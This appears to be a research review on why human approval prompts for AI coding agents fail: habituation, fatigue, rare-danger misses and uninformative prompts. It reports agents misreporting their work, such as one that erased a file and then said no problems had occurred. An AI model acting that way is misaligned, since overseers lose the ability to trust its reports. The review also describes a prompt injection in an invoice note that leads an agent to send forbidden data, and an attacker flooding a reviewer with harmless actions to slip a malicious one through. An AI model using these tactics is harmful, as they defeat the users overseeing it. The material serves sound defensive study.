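Users can become habituated to a warning they have never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) asked 600 online participants to sort pictures of Batman into cartoons and photographs. After each picture, a notification reported their score, and they had to click "continue". A single security warning replaced the notification after either the first picture or the fifteenth. Participants believed they were visiting real outside websites, so the warning seemed to come from one of those sites.

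Some warnings resembled the score notification and others looked quite different. The acceptance rates below follow from the odds that the researchers report.

| Warning | Resembled the notification? | Accepted when shown first | Accepted after 14 notifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Closely | 25% | 46% |
| Install a browser extension | Fairly closely | 25% | 39% |
| Save a program file | No | 3% | 3% |
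| Open a spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |

Fourteen harmless notifications made people noticeably more willing to share their location with a site they didn't know. The result for the browser extension was statistically weaker. To check for tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning, and people responded to it no faster after 14 notifications than at the start.

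It is less certain that visual similarity caused the difference, because the four warnings also asked for different things. Even before seeing any notifications, people were far more reluctant to save a program file than to share their location. The researchers acknowledge that participants may also have learned where to click, which would be closer to habit than habituation. A later paper with the same main title, by Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025), strengthens the case with two field experiments and a brain-imaging study. It reports that making warnings look or work differently from notifications reduces the carry-over, and argues that the carry-over can occur even when people can consciously tell the two apart.

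### What this predicts for agent prompts

A coding agent's request to run tests and its request to delete a folder often appear in the same box, with the same question and buttons. Only the description and the command differ. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested something close to this, using a familiar box in which a line that had never mattered became important. The theory predicts that harmless requests will weaken attention to dangerous ones, and that much of this loss will occur in the first few dozen prompts.

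Agents can also produce those prompts very quickly. The students in the app-store experiment saw an average of 71 warnings in three weeks, while a two-hour agent session like the earlier example could produce 90. At that pace, the user would reach the 22nd prompt in about half an hour. Since rapid repetition speeds up habituation, the app-store figures could understate how quickly people habituate to agent prompts. A weekend away should restore some attention, but the partial overnight recovery in the five-day experiment suggests that Monday's first prompt won't get as much as the very first one did.

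If habituation generalizes, counting only approval prompts will understate the problem. An agent that announces finished subtasks in the same kind of box it uses for approvals would teach its user to ignore that box, even though the announcements require no decision. Prompts from other software could add to the effect. This effect may have a limit. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that habituation can be tied to the setting in which it developed, so someone who ignores prompts in a coding terminal might still read one from an agent that handles their bank account.

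None of these experiments involved AI agents, and the results may differ somewhat for them because a programmer cares about the project, may be curious about what the agent is doing, and sees commands that vary more than a dismissal counter does. The experiments suggest that people will probably notice approval prompts less over time, but only studies of people using agents can show how many harmful requests they approve as a result.

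### Changing the prompt's appearance

In the app-store experiment, refusals fell by 11 percentage points when the warning's design kept changing and by 32 when it stayed the same, so varying the design prevented about two-thirds of the decline. This is a large benefit that requires no extra work from users. Some of it may have come from the designs rather than the variation, because a flashing or pulsing warning can look more serious than a plain one, whether or not the user has seen it before.

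The experiment ended after three weeks, with refusals still falling in both groups. According to the researchers' statistical model, each additional warning reduced the odds of refusal less than half as much when the design kept changing as when it stayed fixed. If that trend continued, the refusal rate would fall to 55% after roughly 160 to 180 warnings with changing designs, compared with about 70 with the fixed design. An agent that produced 90 prompts per session would reach that number in two sessions. This is a crude extrapolation from a slower pace and a different task, but it suggests that changing the design would delay habituation by days rather than months for a heavy agent user.

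Constantly varying the design of prompts also has drawbacks. Interface designers value consistency because it makes software easier to use, and a genuine prompt that looks different every time is harder to tell from a fake. The generalization experiments suggest using one plain design for routine requests and a distinctive one for dangerous requests. The software would then have to recognise which requests are dangerous. If it used the distinctive design too often, people would habituate to that as well.

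Making people interact with the important text remained more effective with repetition, but it takes time. Participants took a median of 37 seconds to do their first mouse sweep and under five seconds once they had learned how. Even then, the sweep added three or four seconds to each dialog, or about five minutes over 90 prompts.

People can also notice a prompt and still not act on what it says. In the retyping design, people had to copy out the line telling them to press "no" before they could press "yes", yet about a quarter did not press "no" the first time. A few may have had a reason, since one participant reported carrying on because the task was fun. In another of the 2013 experiments, some people installed a browser plug-in even though they could afterwards identify its publisher as "Miicr0s0ft".

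In both the dialog and app-store experiments, anyone paying attention could easily choose correctly. The dialog included instructions on which button to press, and the students had a list of four permissions to refuse. When an agent asks to run `python3 setup.py`, even a user who reads the prompt closely has no such guidance.

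## Limited attention and rare dangers: when more prompts make a system less safe

Habituation is only one reason people stop reading approval prompts. A user may also be tired after hours of decisions, busy with something else, or convinced that reading the prompt isn't worth the time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, as a sign that attention is waning. That pattern could appear with any of these causes, which are hard to tell apart from outside and call for different remedies.

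### Worn out, interrupted or unconvinced

*Depletion* is a decline in the quality of someone's decisions after long effort. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it decision fatigue and describes repeated approval requests wearing down scrutiny until review becomes reflexive. The idea is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect. The habituation experiments that checked for general tiredness did not find it, although they were short and no participant had spent a whole day supervising an agent.

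*Interference* occurs when two tasks compete for the same limited attention. Jenkins, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *More Harm Than Good*, measured how it affects people's responses to security warnings. They taught 24 people which browser-extension permissions were malicious and made them pass a quiz. In a brain scanner, each person then memorised a seven-digit code, answered a permission warning while remembering it, and picked the code out of a list. They did this 18 times. In a second round, the warning came after they had picked out the code, and in a third there was no code.

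People disregarded 22.9% of the warnings that interrupted a memory task, 8.8% of those that came just after it, and 7.4% of those they saw with no other task. Doing this simple task when the warning appeared roughly tripled the error rate. Having just finished it made no clear difference, since chance could explain the gap between the last two figures. Activity in the medial temporal lobe, which people need for recalling facts, was lower when a warning interrupted the task, and people with larger drops in activity tended to have larger increases in errors.

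Jenkins and colleagues then worked with Google engineers on a more realistic test. They paid 856 people to watch a short video, summarise it on another website and copy a confirmation code. At one of nine moments, a message from the Chrome browser offered to remove unwanted software. When people were waiting for a page to load, 22% ignored the message, and 24% did so while waiting for the site to process the video. Between 44% and 46% ignored it at other breaks, such as just after the video. Between 74% and 87% ignored it in the middle of an activity, and the rate was highest when people were copying the code they needed to get paid.

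Those people could leave the message on the screen and keep working. An agent usually can't continue until someone answers its approval prompt, so an interrupted user is more likely to click through the prompt than to ignore it. The scanner experiment, in which everyone was supposed to answer, is therefore probably the better guide to approvals.

A programmer watching the agent is much like someone waiting for a page to load, while one answering email is closer to someone interrupted mid-sentence. Agents are attractive largely because people can do other things while the agent works, and that is when interference should be worst. The software could hold a prompt until the user reaches a natural break, but the agent would be idle until then.

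Finally, the user may have made a reasonable decision. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people are often right to ignore security advice, because following it takes up everyone's time and protects only a few people from harm. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. If following the advice takes each user more than about one second a day, it wastes more time than the attack does. Herley estimated that spending a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud would take 365 minutes a year and prevent an expected loss of 2.2 minutes. Herley also knew of no evidence that browser warnings about problems with a site's security certificate had ever saved anyone from harm.

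The same calculation applies to approval prompts. If reading a prompt takes ten seconds and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user spends 10,000 seconds, or about 2 hours and 47 minutes, reading for each dangerous request. Reading is worthwhile only if the average dangerous action would take longer than that to put right. If a careful reader catches only half the dangers, that threshold doubles. A bad edit that the programmer can undo in a minute falls far below it, while a deleted customer database easily exceeds it. Herley thinks security experts tend to talk about the worst case and users respond to the average one, which may explain why designers and users disagree about whether prompts deserve attention.

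But this reasoning only covers the consequences for the user. An agent that leaks customer records harms people who never saw the prompt, so not reading it can be sensible for the user but bad overall. The user also has to guess how common dangerous actions are, usually from past prompts that all turned out to be harmless.

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) makes the related argument that employees weigh the benefits and drawbacks of following security rules, and that their willingness to comply is limited, so an organisation should manage it as it would manage money. On this view, prompts compete with each other and with every other security chore. A programmer who has already changed a password and sat through a training video that morning may have little patience left for the agent's prompts, even if each would be worth reading on its own.

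The three explanations lead to different predictions:

| Cause | After a rest | When the prompt comes between tasks | When the stakes rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depletion | Reading improves | Little change | Some improvement, if the user can still make the effort |
| Interference | No change if the next prompt also interrupts | Reading improves a lot | Little change unless the user drops the other task |
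| A decision that reading isn't worth it | No change | Some improvement, because switching costs less | Reading improves, if the user can see that the stakes are higher |

Jenkins and colleagues provide good evidence for the middle column. The evidence on rest is harder to interpret. The recovery after a day's break in the app-store experiment fits both depletion and habituation, but not a settled decision to stop reading. All three causes could also affect the same person at once. For example, reading takes more effort for a tired user, which makes skipping it more reasonable.

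The last column applies only if users can tell that the stakes have risen. A user who has sensibly decided not to read requests won't notice a dangerous one that looks like all the others.

### Why people miss rare dangers

The *base rate of danger* is the share of requests that a user should refuse. It should be low for a well-behaved agent, but a low base rate makes the remaining dangers harder to catch, even for a rested user who reads every prompt. *Signal detection theory*, the standard mathematics of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, explains why. It distinguishes *sensitivity*, which is how well someone can tell dangerous requests from safe ones, from the *criterion*, which is how much evidence they want before refusing.

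Let *p* be the base rate. Before the user reads a request, the odds that it is dangerous are *p* to 1 − *p*. The user then sees some evidence, such as an unfamiliar web address in the command. The evidence ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence in a dangerous request divided by the probability of seeing it in a safe one. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the odds after reading. Refusing a safe request has a cost, and so does approving a dangerous one (a *miss*). A reviewer who wants the lowest expected cost should refuse only when

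evidence ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss).

If half of all requests are dangerous, the first term is 1. If wrongly approving a request is as harmful as wrongly refusing one, the reviewer should then refuse as soon as the evidence points even slightly towards danger. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the first term is 999, and the same reviewer should refuse only when the evidence is at least 999 times more typical of a dangerous request than of a safe one.

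To see how this affects the *catch rate*, the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer refuses, suppose the evidence from safe and dangerous requests forms two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. The reviewer is equally skilled in every row below, and only the base rate and the costs change.

| Base rate | Cost of a miss, relative to a false refusal | Evidence ratio needed | Dangerous requests caught | Safe requests refused |
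|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Equal | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 1 in 2 | 100 times | 0.01 | Over 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Equal | 999 | 0.7% | Under 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 times | 10 | 44% | 1.6% |

Even when a miss is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, this ideal reviewer catches only 44% of the rare dangers. In 1,000 requests, one of them dangerous, they would also refuse about 16 safe ones. The catch rate returns to 84% only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false refusal, and the reviewer would then refuse about one safe request in six, which few people would tolerate.

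Real people show the same pattern. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, people became much more likely to miss the target when it seldom appeared, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In later experiments, making targets rarer raised the share that people missed from about 10% to between 30% and 40%.

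Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "not there" (their criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average), but their ability to tell whether a target was present (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. Expertise made no reliable difference. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked the data needed for the analysis.

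The most worrying evidence about experts comes from Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Cancer appeared in about 1% of the images the radiologists saw in that period, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed. The comparison isn't perfect, because the setting changed along with the base rate, but radiologists would presumably try harder with apparently real patients than in a test.

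The effect may be much larger at the base rates that matter for agents. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A danger that turns up once in 1,000 requests, or 0.1% of the time, falls in the second group.

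Researchers do not fully agree on why people miss rare targets. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses more to lapses of attention than to cautious judgment. Error rates alone may not settle the question, because a reviewer who daydreams and presses "yes" by default will miss more dangers and refuse fewer safe requests, just as a reviewer whose criterion has shifted would. For an approval prompt, the distinction would matter mainly to someone trying to fix the problem.

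How well results from searching images carry over to reading commands is also uncertain, and feedback may matter. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. They also describe experiments with the opposite result, in which people sorted single items into categories without feedback and stretched a category to include more things as it became rarer. Judging one command at a time is closer to sorting than to searching, so a user who got no feedback might become more suspicious over time. But agent users do get some feedback, and it should push them towards approving, because they see approved commands work and the task move on but may hear nothing if one of those commands also copies a password somewhere.

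The effect is hard to eliminate. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and this also increased false alarms. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards for different targets improved people's detection of the rare ones, but a target's frequency still mattered more than its reward.

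### A model in which asking about everything lets more danger through

If reviewers get worse as prompts accumulate, each prompt about a harmless action slightly reduces the chance of catching a later dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models this trade-off. A program called a guard scores each proposed action for risk from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run without approval, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Lowering the threshold raises the *escalation rate*, the share of actions the reviewer has to judge.

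The reviewer's reliability, the chance of catching a dangerous action that reaches them, depends on how many they have already reviewed:

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)).

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. Up to *C* reviews, the reviewer catches everything. After that, each further review lowers their reliability by two percentage points until it reaches 20%, where it stays. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 100% at the 25th review, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards.

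Dangerous actions can therefore get through either because the guard escalates too little and lets them run without asking, or because it escalates so much that the reviewer is no longer checking properly. Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately ambiguous or disguised, and looked for the escalation rate that let the least danger through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through when asking about everything |
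|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, asking about everything lets more danger through than asking about roughly two-thirds of the actions. If the reviewer never tired, the best policy would be to escalate almost everything, because the guard was poor at sorting these hard cases and Turan treated running a catastrophic action as 50 times worse than a false alarm.

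Turan assumed the fatigue curve and simulated the result without human reviewers, and says that the finding follows from the assumption that reliability falls. The simulation shows that more prompts can make a system less safe if people tire in roughly this way, but it can't show that they do. The percentages are even less certain, because Turan alone labelled the actions, and three language models that also labelled them, each playing a different kind of reviewer, agreed only moderately about which were risky.

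The model differs from ordinary agent use in two other ways. Turan's labels count 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking, so about two-thirds were dangerous. In a normal session, almost every prompt would concern a harmless action, and asking about everything would use far more attention for each danger caught. That should strengthen the case for filtering, provided the guard can recognise the harmless actions. On the other hand, the attention of Turan's reviewer never recovers during a run, whereas a real user can take breaks.

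Under the same assumptions, an attacker can hide one malicious action behind many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, when the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious one got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that escalated 26%, the attack never succeeded until there were about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, the attacker had worn down the reviewer in the second case too, so escalating selectively delayed the attack but didn't prevent it.

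### A break-even test for asking less

A designer can compare the two policies without knowing the shape of the fatigue curve. Suppose a filter refers a share *q* of dangerous actions to the user and lets the rest run. Let *h*(few) be the user's catch rate when prompts are few and *h*(many) the catch rate when the software asks about everything. With the filter, the system stops a share *q* × *h*(few) of all dangerous actions. Without it, the system stops *h*(many). The filter is therefore safer when

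*q* > *h*(many) / *h*(few).

The ratio measures how much of their vigilance users keep when they see many prompts. If they kept all of it, only a perfect filter could be as safe as asking about every action. If they kept half, a filter could let almost half of the dangerous actions run without a prompt and still be safer.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which paid testers caught roughly 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. On these figures, a filter that refers at least 30% of dangerous actions to the user stops more of them than asking about every action, provided prompts are few enough that the user still catches 17% of the dangerous ones (30% of 17% is 5.1%). This holds even though the other 70% may run unchecked.

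That threshold is probably too low. The 5% rate applies only to late prompts, and a user who sees every request is still fairly alert for the early ones. Suppose the catch rate is 17% for the first 50 prompts and 5% for all later ones, and that danger is equally likely at any point. The average catch rate is then 11.7% in a session of 90 prompts and 7% in a session of 300. To match these rates, the filter has to refer 69% of dangerous actions in the shorter session and 41% in the longer one. In a session of fewer than 50 prompts, there is no safety reason to filter under these assumptions, although the user might still want a filter to save time.

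The filter also has to do better than chance. To keep a session of 300 actions within the first 50 prompts, it can refer only one action in six. A filter that chose at random would refer about 17% of the dangerous actions, well short of the 41% needed, so the filter has to pick out dangerous actions at about two and a half times the rate of chance. That is a modest requirement for ordinary mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, but it may be impossible to meet against an attacker who writes commands to get past the filter, because *q* for those commands could be close to zero even if it is high on average.

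The test treats all dangerous actions as equally harmful, so a filter could pass the test while letting the one catastrophic action run. It also assumes the user is as good at catching the dangers the filter refers as the ones it misses. The filter loses less than the formula implies if it mostly refers obvious dangers and misses subtle ones that the user would have missed too, and it gains less if it mostly refers commands that nobody can interpret.

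A system can pass the test and still be unsafe. A filter that refers 90% of dangerous actions to a user who catches 17% of them stops about 15%. This is three times better than 5%, but 85% of the dangerous actions still go ahead. While the user catches only 17% of the dangerous actions they see, even a perfect filter can't raise the total above 17%. Any larger improvement has to come from the user catching more, or from a safeguard that doesn't rely on the user.

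Filtering may itself help the user catch more dangers, because a larger share of the remaining prompts are dangerous. The ideal reviewer in the earlier example, who faced one dangerous request in 1,000 and treated a miss as 100 times as bad as a false refusal, caught 44% of the dangers. If a filter refers 90% of dangerous requests and only 5% of safe ones to that reviewer, about one prompt in 57 is dangerous. The reviewer should then need much less evidence to refuse, and would catch 90% of the dangers they see, or 81% of all dangers, with no change in skill or tiredness. They would also refuse about a quarter of the safe requests they see, but they would see only about 50 of those in every 1,000 actions. This calculation assumes that the user notices things the filter did not use. If both rely on the same clue, such as the word "delete" in a command, the filter has already used most of the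 evidence and the improvement will be much smaller.

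## Prompts that an attentive reader cannot judge

An approval can fail to be meaningful consent even when the user is rested, has seen no other prompt all day and reads every word. Disclosure of material information is one of the usual conditions of consent, and if the prompt leaves that information out, reading it more carefully doesn't help.

### What Android users understood

Early Android phones listed an app's permissions just before installation, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. About 17% of survey respondents said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. In the laboratory, 4 of 24 people looked at them, and 10 didn't know the list existed.

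Apart from these failures of attention, people who did look at permissions often misunderstood them. Each survey respondent answered multiple-choice questions about what three permissions allowed an app to do. Only 8 of the 302 people who completed this quiz, just under 3%, got all three right. People who said they had looked at permissions scored an average of 30.3%, compared with 18.6% for everyone else.

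An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no incorrect ones. About half of the answers included at least one correct option, which suggests that many people knew roughly what a permission concerned but misjudged how far it went. Even when the laboratory participants read out and explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, they were right 39% of the time on average. Only 9 of the 25 correctly said whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

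Felt and colleagues traced many of the mistakes to the wording. Android put the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many people thought it let the app charge their credit card as thought it let the app make calls. Other labels named a resource, such as "full Internet access", and left users to work out the risk. The list also shows only what an app can do. To know that an app cannot send texts, a user has to know that texting has its own permission, one of 134 in the system. Of the 21 people whose app lacked that permission, 11 thought it could send texts, including one who had done some Android programming.

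The researchers advised against letting people approve an app's permissions one by one until they understood permissions better, since this would complicate the screen without giving users more control. The same objection applies to approving an agent's actions one by one. The researchers found that 5 of the 25 participants paid attention at least sometimes and understood permissions reasonably well, and suggested that such people could protect others by writing reviews. Reviews would not help with a command that a model has just written for one user, because nobody else has seen it.

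### The same request in different circumstances

Clearer wording would help only if the prompt described the right thing. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified phones that recorded each time an app used a permission. In one week the phones logged 27 million requests, three-quarters of them from apps that gave no visible sign of running. The researchers then showed participants screenshots taken when an app made a sensitive request, told them what data was involved, and asked whether they would have blocked the request.

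Participants would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests, most often because the data seemed irrelevant to what the app was for. One was happy for a weather app to know their location, while another couldn't see why an alarm clock needed it. People would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% of those from apps running out of sight. When the researchers built a statistical model to predict these decisions, the person, the app and its visibility gave the best fit. Adding the type of data made the model slightly worse, after allowing for its greater complexity. (The type of data mattered more when the screen was off.)

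A typical permission prompt names the app and the type of data but not the circumstances of the request. Asking once, at the first request, doesn't solve this, because a user may allow location access while looking at a map and not expect the app to keep using their location while the phone is in their pocket. Asking every time wasn't practical either, since sensitive requests came about every 20 seconds. The participants were a small group judging in hindsight, and they may have been wrong about what an app needed, but they had more context than a prompt would have given them.

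*Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting, rather than on whether it stays secret. A patient's test results can properly go to a doctor, but sending them to an employer would violate the patient's privacy. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) lists five things that anyone judging a flow of information needs to know: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what terms it passes between them. Under the rival "notice and choice" approach, any practice is acceptable as long as people are told about it and can refuse.

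*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) applies the theory to phones by proposing software that learns when the circumstances have changed and asks again only then. This is harder for agents because one instruction can lead to actions across several services that have different norms and may not be known in advance. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, researchers disagree about whether the theory needs revising, supplementing or replacing for this reason. Some proposed permission systems for agents largely ignore changes in context. Michael and Roesner found two that turn a user's decision about one action into a lasting policy, which the user cannot prevent or reverse.

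Users consider context when they can see it. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 67.3% of software practitioners said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task. Checking whether a request fits the task is sensible, but a harmful request can pass this check if the prompt makes the action look like part of the task.

### How a command hides its effect

The earlier `python3 setup.py` prompt did not show the code that the command would run. A command's effect can also depend on other people's code, the files it finds and the computer's settings, and the prompt may not show any of these.

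For example, programmers use `cargo build` to compile software written in Rust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a project that relies on a malicious package. The package's build script can read the programmer's private key for logging in to other computers, then alter the settings that load whenever they open a command line. The prompt shows only `cargo build`, so to judge it properly, the programmer would have to inspect the build script of every package the project uses.

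A longer command can be just as hard to judge. In another of the paper's examples, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The agent proposed a dense line of code that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched for the result. The prompt also offered a standing rule for `sed -i`, the part of the command that edits files, which could have let through later edits to much more important files.

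A single character can change what a command does. One agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home folder instead, because the command line treats an unquoted `~` as shorthand for that folder.

These cases come from the paper's analysis of 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. The researchers judged that user review had contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in the 31 mentioned earlier, with some reports involving both problems.

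These counts don't measure how often uninformative prompts cause harm. People seldom post about a prompt that worked, and 83 of the 290 reports describe a weakness that nobody had shown to cause damage. A language model also did much of the labelling, although the researchers reviewed its work. The figure of 31 could understate the role of bad prompts, because a user who turned prompts off after failing to make sense of them would be counted under automatic approval. The researchers conclude that people resort to "always allow" because prompts are both too frequent and too uninformative.

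The user could ask the agent what a command will do, but its answer may be wrong. In 68% of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and, just afterwards, reported that no problems had occurred. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 73% of the 115 practitioners surveyed believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 62.6% had doubted an agent's account of its own actions. One interviewee had approved an action, and the agent did something other than what they expected.

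A command's effects are a better source of information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* proposes a file system that lets a command run, holds back its changes and shows the user which files it altered. This works for edits and deletions, but the user still has to give permission before a program reads a private key, because nobody can undo a leak.

### Permitted steps that complete a forbidden task

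Even a prompt that accurately describes the next action can leave out what the user needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in one supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. A few steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

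The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is as expected. The user could study this request closely and find nothing wrong with it, yet approving it would send the auditor the data that the user had said not to send. Plan approval wouldn't have caught the problem either, because the instructions were in a note that the agent had not yet read.

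The paper calls this a *cumulative violation*, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. A *local violation*, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient, is evident from the action and its details. Highlighting the recipient's name would help a reviewer catch the payment but not the problem with the invoices. In terms of contextual integrity, the sender and recipient are right but the kind of information is wrong, and the file name hides this.

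To detect cumulative violations, software has to track where each file came from. The paper's monitor does this with a simple rule. If an agent makes a new file *z* from the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the recorded ancestry *L* of the new file must include the ancestry of every input:

*L*(*z*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ).

The rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps an input in the record even if none of its content ended up in the new file. Ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, since the permitted totals and the forbidden copy come from the same raw rows, so the monitor has to check whether the agent added the rows up or copied them. Nissenbaum asks more generally whether the norms for one set of data are enough to govern what someone derives from it.

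If the monitor can't trace a file's history, it reports the result as unknown rather than safe. A conventional prompt has no way to show "unknown", so the user can't tell whether the request's history is clean or was never checked.

Software doesn't get tired or bored, so the monitor's results are also good evidence that missing information makes cumulative violations hard to catch. In tests with 80 cumulative violations, the full monitor detected 69. It detected only 16 without its record of the accumulated effects of earlier steps, and 30 with that record but without the user's original restriction. Removing the restriction also raised its false alarms from 5 to 15 in 120 harmless cases. A prompt that shows only the next action leaves out both the history and the restriction.

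### Four versions of the same prompt

The paper's comparison of a log with an interface built around consequences, mentioned earlier, was part of a larger experiment. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and gave each person one of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions about actions proposed by an agent, for 960 decisions in total. The unsafe half of the requests included both local and cumulative violations.

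The simplest interface showed a short description of the action, much like an ordinary approval prompt. Another added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. A third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth, which the researchers designed, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. For the invoices, it quoted the user's restriction and stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It linked this statement to the relevant steps so that people could check it, and left them to decide whether the action broke the restriction.

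| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions correct | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

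Fatigue is unlikely to explain the 55% figure. The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, and the participants' only job was to judge the requests. They still approved more than half of the unsafe ones when they saw only a short description.

People approved fewer legitimate requests as the interfaces became more detailed, so some of the improvement could have come from greater suspicion. People with the best interface refused 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of legitimate ones. Under signal detection theory, assuming the same overlapping bell curves as in the earlier example of the ideal reviewer, people with the short description would have had to refuse about 29% of legitimate requests to refuse as many unsafe ones. If that assumption holds, people with the best interface were better at telling the two apart.

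Most of the improvement came from having more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points with the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the same facts were organised by consequence. The second reduction is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, the researchers estimated it at 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

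The evidence that the organised interface saves time is somewhat stronger. People using it took about five seconds less per decision than those with the log, and the interval for that difference narrowly excluded zero. But participants found both interfaces more demanding than the short description, rating their workload at 43 or 44 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 27.

When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved as many unsafe requests with the organised interface as with the log (7 of 30). One sentence may be too little to explain a file that has passed through several intermediate versions. Users could also come to rely on that sentence without checking it. The study used only accurate statements, so it is unclear whether people would notice a wrong one. The researchers recommend testing this next.

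Better information could matter even more for real users, who would face far fewer dangerous requests than these volunteers did. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that one request in 1,000 is dangerous and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false refusal. An ideal reviewer who could tell safe from unsafe requests only as well as the volunteers did would catch about 11% of the dangerous ones with the short description and about 34% with the organised interface. These figures are extrapolated from a small study, and a real, habituated reviewer would probably do worse.

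### Fewer prompts and better prompts

Reducing the number of prompts gives users more time and attention for each one, but no more information about what they are approving. If a coding agent asks for approval only once a day, and the request is to run `cargo build`, the user still can't see what the packages will do. In the invoice example, the request to send `report.csv` would look just as harmless if it were the only one the user saw all week.

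But better prompts take longer to read. The table below applies the study's median times to the two-hour agent session described earlier.

| Prompts in two hours | Time with short descriptions | Time with the organised interface |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 90 | 24 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 300 | 1 hour 22 minutes | 2 hours 46 minutes |

At 33 seconds each, answering 300 prompts would take longer than the session, and answering 90 would take over 40% of it. Few people are likely to keep that up when they can press "Yes" immediately. These figures overstate the time routine commands need, since nobody needs half a minute to judge a familiar test run. But a user who answers dozens of easy prompts in a second or two each may not slow down for the one that needs 33 seconds.

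The two changes work better together. Cutting 90 short prompts to 15 would save the user about 20 minutes, and giving the remaining 15 the fuller treatment would use only about four of those minutes.

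## Why some security warnings are heeded

People evidently don't ignore every security prompt. In May 2013, Firefox users turned back about 93% of the time when the browser filled the window with a warning that the page they had asked for might infect their computer.

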